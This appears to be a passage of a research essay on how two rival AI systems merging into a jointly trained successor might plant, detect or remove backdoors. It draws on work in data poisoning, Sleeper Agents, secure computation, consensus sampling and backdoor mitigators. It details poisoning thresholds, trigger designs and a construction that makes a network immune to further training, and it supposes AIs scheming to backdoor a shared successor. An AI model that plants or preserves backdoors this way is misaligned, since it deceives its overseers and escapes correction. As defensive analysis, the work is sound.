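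- Architecture: in 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that the design of a network can itself respond to a trigger. Such a backdoor survives complete retraining from scratch.
- Data order: in 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker who only rearranges clean examples can make a network learn behaviour of the attacker's choice.
- Initial weights: Goldwasser and colleagues needed only the coins to plant their white-box undetectable backdoors.
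- Code: in 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted backdoors by changing only the code that computes a network's errors. Their attacker never saw the finished network.
- Reward signal: Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite earlier work that poisoned the human ratings used to train a language model. A trigger phrase then made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
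- Data: one contributor among many can plant a backdoor with a tiny share of the examples.

The parties can share control of most of these. They can both read the architecture and code, agree on a fixed rule for the order of the data, and jointly draw the initial weights. Control of the reward signal is harder to share because the grader is often a trained network, and A could plant a backdoor in it. Control of the data is the hardest to share.

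### Poisoning by a minority contributor

The problem first became prominent in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one participant, chosen for a single round, could immediately give the shared model a working backdoor. Pooling the data does not prevent this kind of attack. In *SafeNet* (2022), Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea let one of 20 data owners poison its contribution, and the resulting backdoor worked every time. The usual measures of accuracy did not reveal it.

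A poisoner may need very few documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

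A co-builder that supplies half the data could easily slip in 250 documents, but it would gain little from making the successor write gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test more complex behaviour, or whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and put their models through all the later stages. The models learned to operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software repair, that a certain command belongs with file paths containing a company's name. The command downloads and runs a script that the attacker can rewrite at any time.

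Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents. After three more stages of clean training, they gave each model 32 tries at every request that mentioned such a path. The 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

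A trigger made of rare characters was much weaker, working on 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, it still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though this figure comes from a single run. A few hundred poisoned documents can therefore train a simple behavior into a model, but the only backdoor here that a rival would want and that worked reliably after clean training took hundreds of thousands.

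Evidence also conflicts on whether larger models are easier to poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to shift a model's preferences by planting comments in public discussions. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. All these models are small compared with a successor that could manage the resources of two powerful AIs.

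The attackers in these pretraining experiments were outsiders who did not know the training recipe. A co-builder knows the recipe and can test an attack on small copies of the model. But its rival has all the training data and a strong reason to examine it.

### Training inside a joint computation

Secure multi-party computation lets parties calculate something together without showing each other their inputs. In one common method, each party splits its numbers into random shares. Suppose the parties do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. A's secret is 7, so it keeps 62 and gives B 45, which add up to 107, or 07. B's secret is 20, so it gives A 81 and keeps 39. To add the secrets, A adds 62 and 81 to get 43, and B adds 45 and 39 to get 84. These add up to 127, so the answer is 27. Neither party has learned anything from the share the other gave it.

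Multiplication takes more work. A dealer first gives the parties shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply the secrets x and y, the parties reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and then calculate their shares of

$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b)$$

The parties must therefore exchange messages for every multiplication of two secrets and for every comparison. Training a network takes an enormous number of these operations.

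Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, measured the time and network traffic this kind of training requires on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that is very small by current standards. Training an adapter, a small set of added weights, on 32 sentences took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes of traffic per party over a fast local network, or 27.7 hours over a slower connection. For training all the weights, they cite 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes, which the developers of an earlier system measured on their own hardware.

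Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data that stay encrypted, needs no less computing time. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion parameters this way would take about 4,455 seconds per example on one H200, a high-end AI chip. A million examples would take that chip about 141 years.

Even with this overhead, rivals get too little protection, because Xie and colleagues assume that both parties follow the protocol and that a trusted dealer supplies the random numbers. Other protocols can catch a party that breaks the rules, but *SecDVA* (2026) calls full training under two-party protocols of this kind "impractical in realistic applications".

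A more efficient protocol would still accept poisoned data. As Xie and colleagues note, a party that follows the protocol can choose its own inputs. In the experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, the owner who poisoned its data did nothing else wrong, and the joint computation trained the backdoor into the model. Secrecy helped the poisoner, because nobody else could read its data.

None of this work covers rivals who are willing to share everything. They can get the same assurance about the computation by running the training twice, which takes a tiny fraction of the resources these methods need, and they can also read each other's data.

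### A veto over every source and design choice

The parties could instead agree that nothing enters the recipe until both approve it. This works well for the architecture and the code, but a veto helps with the data only to the extent that inspection can find problems in the data.

Two powerful AIs would have enough computing power to read all the data. By a common rule of thumb, running a text through a model takes about a third of the computing needed to train the same model on it. Recognising the poison is the hard part. Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would need to catch nearly every poisoned document. On their figures, a filter that caught 99% of 500,000 poisoned documents would miss 5,000, twice the 2,500 that still had a small effect. To leave fewer than 250, it would have to catch more than 99.95%.

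The inspector can at least tolerate more false alarms than someone who examines finished weights, because a false alarm about a document removes only that document, while one about the weights can cancel the merger. If the parties have plenty of text, they can throw out a fifth of it on weak suspicion and lose little. Poisoned data also lack the mathematical protection against detection that tampered coins have. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that poisoning would probably fail their definition of undetectability, because spectral tests can expose it. But they were writing about classifiers, and nobody has shown that such tests would find rules stated in ordinary prose.

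Using only public text that neither party supplied would not reliably avoid the problem, because either could have planted documents on the web long before the negotiations, and the attacks by Hu and colleagues require nothing more. Text archived before either AI existed would be safer, although a successor trained only on old text would know less about the present.

A party can also misuse its veto over documents. Party A could reject every accurate account of its own broken promises, and the successor would form too favorable an opinion of A even though it had read nothing false. The parties can limit this by agreeing on general rules for rejecting documents before they look at any. They must finish rejecting documents before they draw the coins, as with any other change to the recipe. This timing doesn't stop ordinary poisoning, which can be done without knowing the starting weights.

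### Opening most of the candidates

Cut-and-choose is an old cryptographic method for keeping someone honest without examining the object that gets used. For a successor, it could work like this:

1. A trains N candidates, each from a different seed, and publishes a fingerprint of each one.
2. A joint random draw picks one candidate to keep.
3. A opens all the others by handing over their seeds, data and training records, and B repeats those runs.
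4. If every repeated run matches, the parties use the candidate that A did not open.

If A tampers with one candidate, it succeeds only if the draw picks that one, which has a chance of 1/N. If it tampers with more, B is certain to open at least one of them. In the merger game used earlier, an honest merger is worth 60 to A, a successful backdoor 110 and no merger 40. If the only penalty for being caught is that the merger fails, A has no reason to tamper when

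$$\frac{110}{N} + 40\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) \le 60$$

This holds from N = 4. If the parties could take everything A has, two candidates would be enough.

Rivals who share everything, however, do better without cut-and-choose. With four candidates, A trains four times and B repeats three of the runs, which makes seven runs in total and still leaves a one in four chance of missing the tampering. If A instead trains one successor and B repeats that run, two runs are enough to catch any tampering. Cut-and-choose makes sense only if the chosen candidate has to stay unopened, for example because its seed must remain secret.

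Opening the runs also can't expose poison in the agreed data, because the same documents went into every candidate.

The method fails if A supplied the coins, because A can then plant a Fourier backdoor in all N candidates and B's repeated runs will still match. The backdoor stays undetectable even after A reveals the coins. Examining many candidates together doesn't help much, because by a standard argument in cryptography, N samples can raise an efficient test's advantage at most N-fold, so a negligible advantage stays negligible.

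The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues is easier to detect, because it leaves a small statistical trace that adds up over many candidates. In a layer that compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 sums, planting the backdoor lowers the total of the squared weights by about 100, while chance moves it by about 1,400. Over 1,800 such layers, the planted reduction would be about 180,000 and the random variation about 60,000, so B would probably notice. The test would take little computation, since the parties need to draw only the first layers, without training anything. A planter who expected the test might be able to correct the total, so B would have to look for other traces too. Nobody seems to have tried this test, and a joint draw makes it unnecessary.

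### Two models that must agree

Chaudhari and colleagues avoid joint training by having each data owner train its own model and taking a majority vote of the models' predictions. An owner who poisons its data therefore corrupts only one vote. In their tests with 20 owners, the method withstood the compromise of as many as nine. Training one network this way was also 39 times as fast as training it under a secure computation among four parties. With only two owners, a majority requires both votes, so the pair can act only when their models agree.

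Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, turn this idea into a rule for models that choose among many possible answers. For two models, it works as follows:

1. Pick one of the models at random and take an answer y from it.
2. Work out the probability that each model would have given y. Call these p_A(y) and p_B(y).
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the smaller of the two divided by their average.
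4. If y fails, start again. After R failed rounds, do nothing.

The average is also the probability that the rule considers y in the first place, so it cancels out. The chance that a given round ends with y is

$$\min\big(p_A(y),\, p_B(y)\big)$$

Over R rounds, the chance of a harmful answer is therefore at most R times its chance under the safer model. The bound holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power, even if nobody knows which model is safer.

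To see how much a backdoor helps here, suppose the pair must decide what to do with a newly found resource. A's model has a backdoor, B's model is honest, and each model assigns these probabilities to the three options.

| Option | B's model | A's model without the trigger | A's model with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the resource evenly | 90% | 85% | 0% |
| Postpone the decision | 9% | 14% | 0% |
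| Give everything to A | 1% | 1% | 100% |

Without the trigger, each round produces a decision with probability 85% + 9% + 1% = 95%, so the chance of deadlock after five rounds is about one in three million. With the trigger, the only option that both models allow is giving everything to A, which has a 1% chance per round. After five rounds, A has a 4.9% chance of getting everything, and the pair does nothing 95.1% of the time. The backdoor therefore gives A little more than a veto in the pair, whereas in a single successor it would have given A the resource for certain.

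A can still use the veto to make an outcome it prefers more likely. If A would rather postpone, it can make its model veto every other outcome. Over five rounds, this raises the chance of a postponement from about 9.5% to 38%. With only one round the chance is 9% either way, so the parties can remove this influence by setting R to 1 and accepting that 5% of ordinary decisions will fail. They must also stop A from raising the same question repeatedly, because the guarantee covers each decision separately. With a 1% chance each time, 100 attempts would give A a 63% chance of getting everything at least once.

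Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on an image generator, using two ordinary sources and a third that hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would pass on a hidden number a third of the time. The rule passed on none in 30 trials, and by R = 4 it always produced a picture. Thirty trials is a small sample, and the researchers describe the test as a sanity check against a deliberately simple adversary.

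#### How the pair can fail

To gain control of the pair, A has to plant a backdoor in B's model as well. It could do so through anything the two models share, such as code, a starting model or public text. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models. The weaknesses that Eggen and colleagues found in honestly trained networks could cause the same problem if both models have them.

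B should therefore build its model separately. But the more the two models differ, the less they may agree. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models can overlap very little in what they write, and that this overlap may shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. The problem is much smaller for yes-or-no decisions. Rivals could let either model write a detailed plan and have both vote on whether to carry it out, although B's model would then have to understand any plan that A's model wrote.

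*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that adversarial control of the unsafe models sharply weakens consensus sampling, and proposes identifying those models and excluding them from decisions. That may work for a large group with a safe majority, but in a pair, excluding either model would give the other sole control.

A's gain from a veto also depends on what happens in a deadlock. Suppose the pair returns each side's original resources, so that both get the 40 they would have had without merging. A would then get 40 instead of 60 by using a backdoor, so it has no reason to plant one. But if a deadlock leaves a shared power grid idle, and A loses 5 while B loses 30, A can demand almost 30 from B for lifting its veto. The parties would have to choose a fallback in which neither loses much more than the other, which may be difficult after years of joint investment.

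### A merged successor or a standing coalition

Dai's merger saves resources because the original agents shut down and nobody has to supervise the successor. A pair of models loses much of that advantage. Each side leaves behind a model that it trained alone, and nothing forces either model to serve the compromise. The pair could act as a standing coalition in which each model uses its veto to hold out for its own side's interests in every decision.

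The arrangement would be closer to a merged successor if both sides trained their models to serve the same compromise and both succeeded. The models would then agree on most decisions, and the veto would matter only when something went wrong. B can't confirm that A's model has the agreed goal, but B has less need to, because its own model can block any action it recognises as a breach.

The parties do fully share the rule that combines the two votes, which is a short program that both can read, like the written successor in Dai's original proposal. The parties could enforce this rule by splitting a signing key between the models, so that neither can sign a command alone, and by handing their resources to machines that execute only signed commands. Each side would then have to check that the other's machines reject unsigned commands, which is a problem of hardware and physical security.

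Unlike a single successor, this arrangement also requires the parties to decide who controls upgrades. If A can upgrade its model freely, that model may become capable enough to propose plans whose consequences B's model can't foresee, and B's model will approve them even if it has no backdoor. If every upgrade needs B's consent, B can insist on keeping the two models evenly matched, but both may then fall behind an outside rival that upgrades freely.

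## Retraining, and removing a backdoor without finding it

If two rivals can't rule out a backdoor in their successor, they could try to disable it without first establishing that it exists. They could train the successor further, hoping to overwrite the backdoor, or leave the weights alone and process the successor's answers so that a backdoor no longer affects them. Further training isn't guaranteed to work, and whoever planted the backdoor can prepare for it. Some ways of processing the answers are proven to work, but only for tasks whose correct answers have a simple mathematical structure.

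### A network that training can't change

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the score. It therefore does nothing if no small change to any single weight affects the output. Goldwasser and colleagues used this fact in 2022 to prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that further training does not change it. The rewritten network gives the same output as the original on every input, is about three times as large and has one extra layer.

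For a network that answers 0 or 1, the construction has two steps:

1. Put three copies of the network side by side and give them the same input.
2. Add a final unit that adds up the three answers and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.5.

When all three copies answer 1, the total is 3. A change to one weight can spoil only one copy, and the total is then 2, which still gives 1. When all three answer 0, a spoiled copy raises the total to 1, which still gives 0. The final unit has slack as well, since any threshold between 0 and 3 gives the same result. So for the rewritten network N′, every weight w and every input x,

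$$\frac{\partial N'(x)}{\partial w} = 0$$

The gradient of any loss computed from the outputs is therefore zero too, and a million training steps change as little as one.

The theorem is less useful to someone planting a backdoor than it sounds, because it covers only gradient descent. A rival that inspects the weights will see three identical networks and a vote that combines their outputs. It can delete two networks and train the third, which gives the same answers. If the agreed recipe doesn't call for three copies, their presence is already a breach. The proof also leaves out weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the outputs.

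Even without this protection, the signature backdoor usually survives further training. Gradient descent can adjust the signature check only if some training example activates it, and nobody without the signing key can produce such an example. The check therefore outputs the same rejection for every training example. If its final unit outputs zero for all negative values, the updates to the check's weights are all zero.

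Weight decay might eventually weaken the check. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, each step shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000, so 100,000 steps would leave the check's weights at 37% of their original size. Training would keep restoring the weights that the successor needs for ordinary work, but not the check's weights. A planter who expected this could probably build a check that works across a range of weight sizes.

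### Retraining and the backdoors in the coins

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoors they planted through the randomness used in training can be made to survive gradient descent. Whether the Fourier backdoor survives depends largely on which weights the retraining changes. Retraining only the output layer does not remove it, because the key reverses every feature, and therefore the decision, whatever the output weights are.

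Changing the first layer could ruin the key. Suppose the key alters 100 numbers. It is then about 20 long, and each direction in the first layer is about 10 long over those positions. If retraining moves a direction by 0.25 in some way unrelated to the key, the part of that movement along the key is typically about 0.025, so the product of direction and key shifts by about 20 × 0.025 = 0.5 turns. That is enough to turn a reversal into no change. Retraining that moved every direction by 2.5% of its length would therefore probably ruin the key, unless the planter found a way to make the changes miss it, which nobody has proved impossible.

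Co-builders have a simpler option for such a network, which is to draw a new first layer jointly and fit new output weights to it. Training adjusts only the output weights, so this takes no more work than the original training did.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and noise

Choudhary and colleagues tested retraining on their backdoored deep image classifiers of May 2026, fine-tuning them on 1% of the training data for 20 passes. In a ResNet-18 that read traffic signs, the trigger's success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9%. But on CIFAR-10, the small convolutional network and the vision transformer still assigned at least 99% of triggered pictures to the planter's chosen class after every pass. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is unreliable as a defence on its own. A rival that can't detect the backdoor also can't tell whether fine-tuning has weakened it.

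Eggen and colleagues also tried treatments that took less computation. Pruning removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean pictures, on the theory that a backdoor is located there. Clipping limits the size of the largest weights, and noise adds a small random number to every weight. They applied each treatment as strongly as they could without losing more than 5% of accuracy on clean pictures. Results differed widely across their 16 combinations of network and class pair, but on average the trigger worked 93% of the time before treatment, 88% after pruning, 82% after clipping and 83% after noise.

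| Network and change of class | Never backdoored | Backdoored | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 85% |
| ResNet-18, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 100% | 73% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, erythroblast to basophil (blood cells) | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| ResNet-18, one tissue type to another | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
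| Vision transformer, lymphocyte to monocyte (blood cells) | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% | 71% |

Eggen and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that none of the defences neutralised the attack without making the network unusable. Clipping removed most of the backdoor's effect in the third and fourth rows of the table, judged against how often the same trigger fools a network that never had a backdoor, which is the fair comparison. In the fourth row, though, pruning made the trigger work better. No defence worked well in every case, so a defender would have to know which one to use.

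They also fine-tuned for five passes, the same number they had used to adapt the networks to each set of pictures, and report that the attack's success rate stayed high. They argue that training doesn't tend to remove the backdoor because it lies along a direction the network needs for its ordinary work.

### Language models

The best-known evidence about language models comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers bring out. The backdoor survived all three and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger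 more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

Those models are now old, and their backdoors used no cryptography. In more recent work, the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues slowly weakened under further clean training, while the command backdoor of Hu and colleagues largely survived it in their biggest model. These models were small compared with a successor, but neither result gives a rival much reason to expect ordinary further training to remove a backdoor from one.

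### Starting again from random weights

Eggen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning always works if it goes on long enough, because it then amounts to training the network again. Choudhary and colleagues tried twenty passes through 1% of the data, which takes very little computing, about as much as a fifth of one pass through all of it. Training afresh takes a whole run, but nothing in the old weights can affect the new ones, and the parties don't have to guess how much retraining is enough.

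A fresh training run may be worthwhile for rivals. With the payoffs used earlier, an honest merger gives each party 20 more than no merger. If only a fresh run would persuade them to merge, the run is worth up to 40 to the two of them together.

A fresh training run needs the same precautions as any other, including jointly drawn random coins and a check that the training used them. It also repeats any flaws in the training recipe. If poisoned documents put the backdoor into the old successor, the same documents will put it into the new one, and a backdoor in the architecture will still be there. A fresh run also would not remove the weaknesses that honest training creates.

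### Averaging over nearby inputs

A rival can also leave the successor unchanged and query it differently. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version of randomised smoothing in which the user averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of an input. The noise destroys any trigger that depends on exact digits.

Suppose the model h gives answers between −1 and 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The smoothed model h̃ then satisfies

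$$|\tilde h(x) - \tilde h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|$$

where e is about 2.718. This holds for every model, however maliciously someone built it. Smoothing also blurs the correct answers, and the bound on the extra error is 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of inputs and L is the fastest rate at which the true answer changes. The user can measure this loss of accuracy on ordinary examples before relying on the smoothed model.

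The method works if the trigger is small compared with the noise. For a Fourier key of length 20 in a network with 100 inputs, σ must be about 77 for the bound to guarantee that the key changes the answer by no more than 1, although the key alters each input by only about 2. The bound on the extra error is then about 1,540 times L, so it is useful only if the true answer hardly depends on the input. These bounds are probably loose, but a planter who knows σ can still choose a larger trigger, and a user who raises σ in response gets worse answers.

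Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, raise a more basic objection. A planter who cares about one particular input can corrupt the model's answers on everything near it. The model then gives the same wrong answer on every noisy version of that input, so the average is wrong too. The neighbourhood is such a small share of all possible inputs that the model's measured accuracy doesn't noticeably fall. To get around this, a defender has to query the model on inputs far from the one that matters.

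### Correcting a program without finding its errors

Computer scientists worked out how to do this in the 1980s for programs that make mistakes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. P gives a wrong answer on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random, and the user doesn't know which. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

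$$C(x, y) = P\big(P(x + u) + P(y - u)\big)$$

where P(x + u) stands for the program's answer when asked to add x and u. Since u cancels out, C gives the right sum whenever all three answers are right. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 45 and u = 81, the program should return 18 for 37 + 81, 64 for 45 − 81, and 82 for 18 + 64, which is also 37 + 45.

The probability that all three answers are right is about 0.85³, or 61%, which is worse than the 85% average from asking P directly. But if P is wrong about 37 + 45, it gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked, while C has a new 61% chance of being right with each new u. The user therefore repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. Even if all the wrong answers agreed, the majority would be wrong only about 1% of the time after 101 repetitions and about once in 40,000 after 301.

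The user never learns which sums P gets wrong. The researcher Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 backdoors, compared this kind of removal to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method in the addition example would still fail against a planter. The errors in that example are scattered at random, whereas a planter could corrupt every sum that begins with 37. Those sums make up only 1% of the inputs when n is 100, but C always queries one of them when x is 37. A method that is safe against planters must therefore make each query, taken by itself, look like a random draw from all possible inputs, whichever input the planter has targeted.

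### What a mitigator guarantees

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a procedure of this kind a mitigator. They define a backdoor very broadly. Many models have an error rate below some level ε₀, and a planter is anyone who picks one of them with bad intent. In their example, a firm supplies a tax authority with a model that flags suspicious returns. The firm might sell small changes to a return that get it approved, as in the loan example, or build in a secret list of people the model never flags. The definition covers both, although the list needs no trigger.

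The mitigator receives the suspect model f and, if it needs them, some correctly labelled examples. For each task, the defender fixes a range of clean models in advance, without reference to f. Let G(f) be the distribution of the mitigator's output when it starts from f, and let G* be the distribution of clean models. The strictest version of security requires that for every f with an error rate of at most ε₀,

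$$d_{TV}\big(G(f),\, G^*\big) \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

and that the output is almost always accurate. The planter may choose any accurate model it likes, but the result is practically the same whichever it chooses, so its choice has no influence left.

The user can check that f is accurate enough by testing it on random examples, but must assume that the true answers belong to a family the mitigator can handle. Nothing else about f matters, and the mitigator only queries f and never uses its weights. A cryptographically perfect backdoor is therefore no harder to remove than a crude one.

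A mitigator also has to use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could ignore f and start again. A global mitigator produces a complete clean model, while a local mitigator cleans one answer at a time. Local mitigation can take far fewer resources, but the user has to keep the suspect model and run the procedure for every question.

### A global mitigator for simple yes-or-no rules

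The global mitigator in the 2024 work handles inputs that are lists of bits, each written as +1 or −1. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of some of the bits. For instance, the majority of three bits is

$$\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1 x_2 x_3$$

A function is "Fourier-heavy" if each of these weights is either zero or at least some size τ, which is ½ here. The mitigator works in three steps:

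1. It questions f with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a method from 1980s cryptography that finds every product with a large weight. It keeps all those with a weight of at least 2τ/3 and none with a weight below τ/2.
2. It estimates the weight of each product on the list from fresh, correctly labelled examples and makes no further use of f.
3. It returns the weighted sum of these products.

The planter can interfere only in the first step, and f is too accurate to allow it. In the majority example, the theorem allows f to be wrong on at most 1 input in 576. The proof shows that errors this rare change no weight by more than 0.17. The four true weights therefore stay above 0.33, all the others stay below 0.17, and the algorithm returns the same four products whatever the planter did.

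The class includes rules that depend on only a few of the inputs, and shallow decision trees, which reach an answer by applying a few yes-or-no tests. These can be much harder to learn from scratch than to clean. With 1,000 input bits and rules that depend on about 10 of them, the known general learning method takes about 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, steps, and researchers conjecture that no fast method exists. The mitigator's running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of input bits.

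However, such rules can have weights as small as 0.002, and the theorem then requires f to be wrong on no more than 1 input in 36 million. This looks stricter than necessary for yes-or-no answers. If two such functions disagree on a fraction q of inputs, none of their weights can differ by more than 2q, so an error rate of about 1 in 6,000 should be low enough to produce the same list. The theorem also requires the inputs to be uniformly random bits, unlike loan applications or sentences.

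### Local mitigators for straight lines and curves

Suppose the true answer is a number that is close to a linear function of n inputs, as the cost of an order is a linear function of the quantities. The user wants the answer at a point x\* that the planter may have chosen. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues draw two random points that lie on a straight line with x\*, evaluate f at both, and extend the line through the two results to estimate the answer at x\*. They repeat this with new points and take the median of the estimates.

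The hard part is drawing the points, because each must be uniformly distributed over all possible inputs to make hitting a corrupted one unlikely. Picking points evenly along the line would put too many of them near x\*. If the inputs fill a 100-dimensional ball centred on x\*, only about one part in 10³⁰ of the volume lies within half the radius. Almost all uniformly random points are close to the surface, so the procedure has to choose distant points more often, in the right proportion.

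This also makes the method sensitive to small errors. In 100 dimensions, the two points might lie at distances of 0.99 and 0.98 from the centre. If each answer is off by 0.001, the extended line can be off by almost 0.2 at x\*, about 200 times the error in each answer. So for the cleaned answer to be accurate to within δ, the theorem requires most of f's answers to be accurate to within δ/20n. But the mitigator needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with n.

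Within the margin δ, the planter still fully controls the answer. If a successor used the cleaned figure to divide 1,000 units of some resource, and the margin were 1%, the planter might gain 10 units every time. An improved version of the method compares f with some labelled examples, estimates the bias that the planter has introduced and subtracts it, so that the errors average out to zero. This requires the random noise in the true labels to be harmless, and the planter can still make the answers more or less variable.

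For curves described by a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator fits the curve through d + 1 points on a line instead of two. This multiplies the errors by about (nd²)ᵈ. With n = 100 input variables and d = 3, the factor is 900³, or about 700 million, ignoring constants. A trained network is very unlikely to be precise enough on most inputs to offset this. Where the method does apply, it needs far fewer examples than learning the polynomial from scratch, which takes a number that grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to d.

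### When there is no structure to use

The 2024 work also proves that mitigators need such assumptions. A mitigator's one advantage over someone who trains a new model is that it can query f on inputs of its choice. This helps very little if the true answers follow no pattern. For example, suppose the true answer for each of a million inputs is a random yes or no. A mitigator that queries f on 10,000 inputs learns at most 10,000 true answers and can only guess at the rest. Someone with about 20,000 random examples would expect to know at least as many without querying f.

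A mitigator also needs assumptions about the inputs. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that if a learning method has to work for every possible distribution of inputs, asking questions doesn't make it essentially faster, because the learner can collect a large enough random sample and look up the answer to every question there. So no mitigator that works for all distributions can beat training afresh by much, even when f has no backdoor. This result concerns mitigators that only ask questions, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that a mitigator with access to the weights might still do better.

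### The defendability game

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied defenders who do have full access. Their game starts with a function f from a known class and an input chosen at random to be the trigger. An attacker replaces f with another function from the class that differs from f on the trigger but agrees with it on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives the altered function and an input, and must say whether the input is the trigger. A class is defendable if the defender can nearly always do this.

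Any class of functions that is easy to learn from examples is also easy to defend against backdoors. The defender labels random inputs using the suspect function, trains a new function on them and checks whether the two agree on the input being tested. If the backdoor changes the output for one in a million random inputs and learning takes 10,000 examples, the chance that any example has a wrong label is at most 1%. For decision trees of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that is faster than any known way to learn them. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, as Kalavasis and colleagues also assumed for their backdoors, no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of moderate size. A large neural network can compute more or less anything such a program can, so belonging to that class does not protect a successor.

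The rules also help the defender by requiring the attacker's method to work for a random trigger, whereas in a merger the planter could pick the trigger that is easiest to hide. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do the opposite, letting the attacker pick the input but not the true answers. They also require less of the defender, who must produce an accurate answer that doesn't depend on the planter's choices but need not recover the original function's output.

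### What two rivals could clean

A mitigator for the whole successor would need true answers with a known structure, and it is hard to say what those would be. When the successor decides whether to build a power station on land both parties wanted, no fact of nature determines whether the decision honours the compromise. If the parties defined the right answer as whatever an honestly trained successor would decide, they would need such a successor to produce labelled examples, and they could then use it instead.

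If the parties could instead write the compromise down as a formula, they wouldn't need to train that part. Dai's weighted average is a linear function of the two parties' utilities. A local mitigator can clean that kind of function, but a one-line program can compute it without any risk of a backdoor. The parties would still have to train the components that estimate what each action would lead to and how much each party would value the result.

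Some of those components do answer questions of fact. One might predict a grid's output from the settings of 100 power stations, a relationship that could be close to linear over a limited range. Another might decide whether a machine is faulty from a few of its many sensors. In both cases the parties can measure the true answer in the world, and they can give the component random inputs that still make sense. If someone planted a backdoor to make the grid forecast wrong on one particular day, the cleaned forecast for that day would depend on the component's answers for thousands of unrelated settings.

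Even then, the parties would have to meet some conditions. Neither may control the labelled examples, since a party that supplied false measurements would be deciding which answers the mitigator treats as correct. They should draw the mitigator's random numbers only after the component is final, or the planter could corrupt exactly the inputs the mitigator will use. The component must also be a fixed function that keeps no memory of earlier queries. A successor that remembered them might recognise the pattern of a mitigator's queries and change its answers, and the proofs don't cover that case.

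The components of a successor that most need cleaning fit these conditions worst. A component that reads a treaty, judges whether a rival's ally has broken it or draws up a plan for the next century takes text as input, and random strings of characters are not meaningful text. Small changes of wording can also reverse the right answer, so linear functions and low-degree polynomials approximate it poorly. For these components, the parties would have to rely on how they trained the successor.
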